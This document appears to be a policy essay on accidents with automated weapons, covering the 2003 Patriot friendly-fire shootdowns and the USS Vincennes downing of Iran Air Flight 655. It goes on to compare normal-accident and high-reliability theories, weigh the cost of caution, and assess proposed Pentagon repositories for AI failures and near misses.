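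The Patriot's history shows that a clean record can mislead. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an Army engineering psychologist. Patriots hit no friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, though there were anecdotal reports that they had nearly fired on some in automatic mode. Hawley writes that the Army was pleased with its performance and grew complacent, then reduced its crews' training and experience.

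### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at those it classifies as hostile. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. This mode came from Safeguard, an older system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Unlike Safeguard, the Patriot works in airspace where friendly jets fly.

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire. They could not see the aircraft itself because, according to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

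Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. In early April, radar interference produced a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

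False tracks were a familiar problem by then. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who spent time with a Patriot battery during the war, said in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that the system showed crews missiles that did not exist and labelled friendly aircraft as missiles.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, investigated the Patriot's performance. Its public summary and Hawley's two accounts show how many controls had failed:

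| Control | Before the shootdown | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Operational tests | Several tests had shown that the software misclassified objects | Developers had not fully fixed the problem, and training did not cover it |
| Friend-or-foe radio signals | Many exercises had shown that the signals worked badly | They worked badly again |
| Limits on automatic mode | Guidance in 1984 told crews not to use it | Crews used it with friendly aircraft nearby |
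| Rules of engagement | Batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles | The software classified the Tornado as one |
| Human supervision | Operators could stop an engagement | The Army had trained them to trust the software |
| Launchers on standby | Commanders added this after the Tornado | An order to get ready caused a launch |

The Army knew from testing that the software misclassified objects, but it assumed that operators would compensate. Hawley says nobody tested this assumption. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the known weakness of the friend-or-foe system had never led to a robust fix.

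Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, of which nine hit ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, a friendly-fire share of 18%. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* cites the television programme *60 Minutes*, which counted three friendly targets in 12 uses. The extra case may be an incident in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. If so, Hawley's count is the better measure of the Patriot's mistakes.

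The 18% figure describes how often a Patriot launch was a mistake, not how likely a Patriot was to fire at a friendly jet. It depends partly on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 90 instead of nine and the Patriots had intercepted them all, the friendly-fire share would have fallen to about 2% with no improvement in the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down one aircraft for every 20,500. That rate is closer to the risk a pilot faced on each flight, although many flights never came near a Patriot.

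Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 20,500 would take about 61,000 simulated flights without a failure, so the Army could hardly have shown in advance that no shootdown would occur. But ordinary tests had already found the fault without that many trials.

### What changed after the shootdowns

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so Hawley says the order effectively took the Patriot out of the fight. The batteries did not fire again during the war, and Iraq happened to launch no more ballistic missiles. The record after the order therefore can't show whether the new rule made crews better at telling friend from foe.

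The Army later added oversight to engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. It also tested new software meant to correct many of the problems from Iraq. Hawley (2007) reports that shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent in that test, yet the request to release the software mostly ignored the human errors and poor training. Ten years later, he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when crews met situations they had not trained for.

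Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has some interest in showing that he was right. But the Defense Science Board reached much the same view of the operators' role and recommended giving them more oversight and control.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for certifying weapons before the Pentagon signs a contract and holds that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. The Patriot's record partly supports this. Its automatic mode gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement, and nobody could redesign it during a war. Commanders did change the rules for using it within days, but one change contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 and the other left troops with little protection from missiles.

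### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport. Seven minutes later, the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had recorded the radar data and the crew's use of their consoles, so the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could compare the recorded data with what the crew reported.

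| | Recorded data and later analysis | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, and at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Descending, later given as 7,800 feet |
| Speed | 383 knots at impact | Increasing, later given as 445 knots |
| Radio identification | A civilian code | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside its assigned airway, about 3 nautical miles from the centre | Veering into an attack position |

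A console setting probably led the crew to label the airliner an F-14. A sailor selected the airliner on a device that reads identification codes, but the device kept receiving signals from near the airport unless its operator moved the reception area by hand. He left the area there for almost 90 seconds. The device apparently picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and he announced an F-14.

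Another sailor then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own display should have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already believe. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed on the sailor's reports without checking the display in front of him. One officer did suggest that the aircraft might be commercial.

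The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. The aircraft did not answer repeated warnings. Five days earlier, the regional command had sent its ships a schedule that listed Flight 655, but the airliner left 27 minutes late, so the schedule did not establish whether the aircraft was the airliner.

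The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. This is good evidence that people can misread accurate data under stress, but weaker evidence that an autonomous ship would not have shot down the airliner. Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, and the crew had labelled the contact "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone mentioned an F-14. Even with accurate altitude data, a system programmed to fire at any contact with that label that kept approaching and ignored warnings would also have fired.

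Senior officers also disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one report was decisive. He also defended the captain's decision and put most of the blame on Iran. The military was judging its own people, and the published version omits most of the rules of engagement, so readers can't fully check whether the captain followed them.

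The Aegis had design weaknesses even when it worked as intended. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended looking at a way to display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The defence secretary announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

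More human involvement would have been a sensible remedy for the Patriot, whose software was wrong, but would not have helped much on the Vincennes, where several people were already involved and repeated one another's mistakes. Both crews most needed a quick, independent check on the target's identity. A simple alert that the aircraft was climbing might have helped the Vincennes crew more than an extra officer or a more autonomous weapon.

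### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in some systems because of how they are built. Their parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee or quickly understand, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next with little time to step in. Small failures will then sometimes combine into a disaster, even if everyone is competent. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they can still be rare. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

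Other researchers replied that some organisations run complex, dangerous systems for years with remarkably few accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, whose work Hawley (2017) summarises, call these "high-reliability organisations". Their examples include air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. People in these organisations stay alert to small errors and correct them before they grow. On this view, good training and leadership can offset much of the technology's danger.

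Hawley calls operator mistakes like those of 2003 normal accidents in Perrow's sense, and says that Patriot units do not qualify as high-reliability organisations. The F/A-18 case fits Perrow's theory well, because commanders added a safeguard that combined with automatic mode, a false track and an ambiguous order in a way nobody intended. The loss of the Tornado fits less well, because the software was already known to misclassify objects, and an organisation that took its own test results seriously might have prevented the accident.

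Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) on American nuclear weapons, which had never exploded by accident or started a war. That record seemed to support the high-reliability view, so Sagan looked for near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. This set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, where pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. In 1968 a nuclear-armed bomber crashed near an early-warning radar base in Greenland. It was there partly to check whether the base was still intact if communications failed. If it had hit the base, this safeguard could have made the accident look like an attack.

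Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. He also found that organisations learned poorly from near misses, partly because the people involved had reasons to hide or play down their mistakes.

Near misses can support either theory, however, because in each one something failed and something else prevented the accident. A near miss is some evidence that the controls work if a safeguard designed for the purpose stopped the accident, but it is more a sign of luck if an officer had to improvise with a car. The false alarm of September 1983, which *Army of None* describes, falls in between. A Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the report was false. The system left room for his judgment, but another officer might have judged differently.

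Neither Perrow's theory nor the high-reliability view is easy to disprove. Perrow's theory includes no estimate of how often accidents will occur, so a long period without one is compatible with it. After an accident, supporters of the high-reliability view can always say that the organisation was not a high-reliability one.

The theories make different predictions about military AI. If Perrow is right, accidents should occur even in careful units with weapons that have passed every review, and they should become more common as armies connect more autonomous systems to one another. The best remedies would be to connect fewer systems and leave more time between detection and firing. If the high-reliability researchers are right, units with experienced crews, demanding exercises and honest reporting should have far fewer accidents than other units using the same weapon. An army could test this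 by comparing units, provided it recorded how often each one used the weapon.

Machine learning probably makes Perrow's case stronger, because operators find it harder to work out why a learned system did something. Armies may also find the high-reliability remedy difficult to adopt. Hawley says Patriot crews are routinely reassigned before they become truly proficient, and frequently retraining a weapon's software would make their experience outdated sooner.

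### The cost of caution

People can also die when a weapon fails to fire. In February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans after a Patriot battery failed to track it. A congressional audit quoted by The Register (2004) blamed a software problem. The Army had already written a correction that would have saved lives if installed in time, but it reached the base the day after the attack.

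The Patriot batteries used in 2003 may also have saved more people than they killed. None of the nine Iraqi missiles they engaged caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Many of those missiles might have landed harmlessly anyway, so nobody can say how many lives the batteries saved. But if a rule had kept the batteries out of the war to protect friendly aircraft, more people could easily have died than the three they killed.

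The Army had more options than that, however. It could have kept automatic mode for ballistic missiles while fixing the friend-or-foe system and giving returning aircraft protected routes, two changes the Defense Science Board later recommended. A fair estimate of what is lost through caution compares a weapon with the best available alternative, which is rarely to have no weapon.

Supporters of autonomy similarly argue that if a machine attacks the wrong people less often than soldiers do, more civilians are harmed each month that further testing delays its use. Ramos's mistaken order in Afghanistan shows that experienced soldiers can make serious errors, but one incident can't show that a machine would do better. Testing the argument would require giving people and software the same scenes, with the same information and time, and counting both wrongful attacks and missed threats. The inquiries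 into the Patriot and the Vincennes did not make this comparison. In the Army's Maven figures, soldiers correctly identified a tank more often than the software did, but those figures compare only recognition and come from an older version of the software.

Even with good measurements, the choice between fielding a system now and testing it longer would depend on the chance of a hidden fault. Suppose an army's soldiers make 12 wrong attacks a year, and a new autonomous system would make six if it works as expected but 60 if it has a hidden fault. Another year of testing would certainly find any such fault, but the soldiers would make 12 wrong attacks in the meantime. If q is the chance of a hidden fault, fielding the system at once leads to an expected 6(1 − q) + 60q wrong attacks that year. Waiting is better when q is above one in nine, or about 11%.

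Suppose the army monitors the system closely enough to notice the fault after two months and withdraw it. The faulty system would make ten wrong attacks before its withdrawal, and the soldiers would make another ten in the rest of the year, totaling 20 instead of 60. The threshold rises to 43%. Good incident reporting therefore makes it less dangerous to field a useful weapon early, so people who want faster deployment have good reason to support such reporting.

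### Collecting failures and near misses

The Senate committee's draft defence act provides for a "centralized" repository of failures and near misses, according to the committee summary quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). According to MeriTalk, a related programme in the House bill would identify, track, analyse and fix AI-related problems across the department, from development to operation.

Both plans could fill large gaps, but they might cover different accidents. The House programme would probably cover targeting software, including whatever role it played in the Minab strike. The programme might miss a system like the 2003 Patriot, which the Pentagon might not count as AI because engineers wrote its rules by hand. A combined plan could avoid this by covering any automated function that contributes to a decision to use force.

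It is unclear whether either plan will become law. On July 23, the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its bill, according to BillTrack50. In late October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act.

The Patriot's history suggests that a repository would not achieve much. The Army already had test reports about misclassified objects, exercise results about the friend-or-foe signals, and a warning from one of its psychologists. A repository might have put these in one place, but somebody would still have had to act on them. It would be more useful if repeated reports of the same fault automatically delayed the next software release, or required a named official to explain in writing why the weapon should stay in service.

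People also have to be willing to report mistakes and near misses. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, an example of hindsight bias. An operator who has seen a colleague reprimanded may keep quiet about a near miss that nobody else noticed. Since 1976, American civil aviation has reduced this problem by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The military could let operators report to an office outside the chain of command, though it would still need to discipline reckless behaviour.

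Automatic recordings would help when witnesses are silent or mistaken. Four members of the Vincennes crew thought the airliner was descending, and without the ship's data tapes, investigators might have believed them. But the Defense Science Board often had too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong with the Patriots. The Senate committee's separate requirement that weapons record how they select targets would make the repository much more valuable.

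A list of incidents also can't produce an accident rate unless the military records how often it uses each weapon. NASA's reports have this limitation because pilots submit them voluntarily. For each weapon, the repository would need the number of engagements, the hours spent in each mode and, ideally, the number of friendly or civilian objects the weapon tracked without firing. Much of this would have to stay secret, but auditors with security clearances could calculate the rates and publish whether they were rising or falling.

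Near misses are particularly useful because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a class of weapon carries out 500 engagements a year and one in 1,000 is a wrongful attack. With only one accident every two years, it could take decades to tell whether a new safeguard had halved the rate. If there were 20 near misses for every accident, the repository would collect about ten a year, and a fall to five would be fairly clear after several years. Analysts would have to be careful with the early figures, since reports could rise simply because crews had become more willing to make them.
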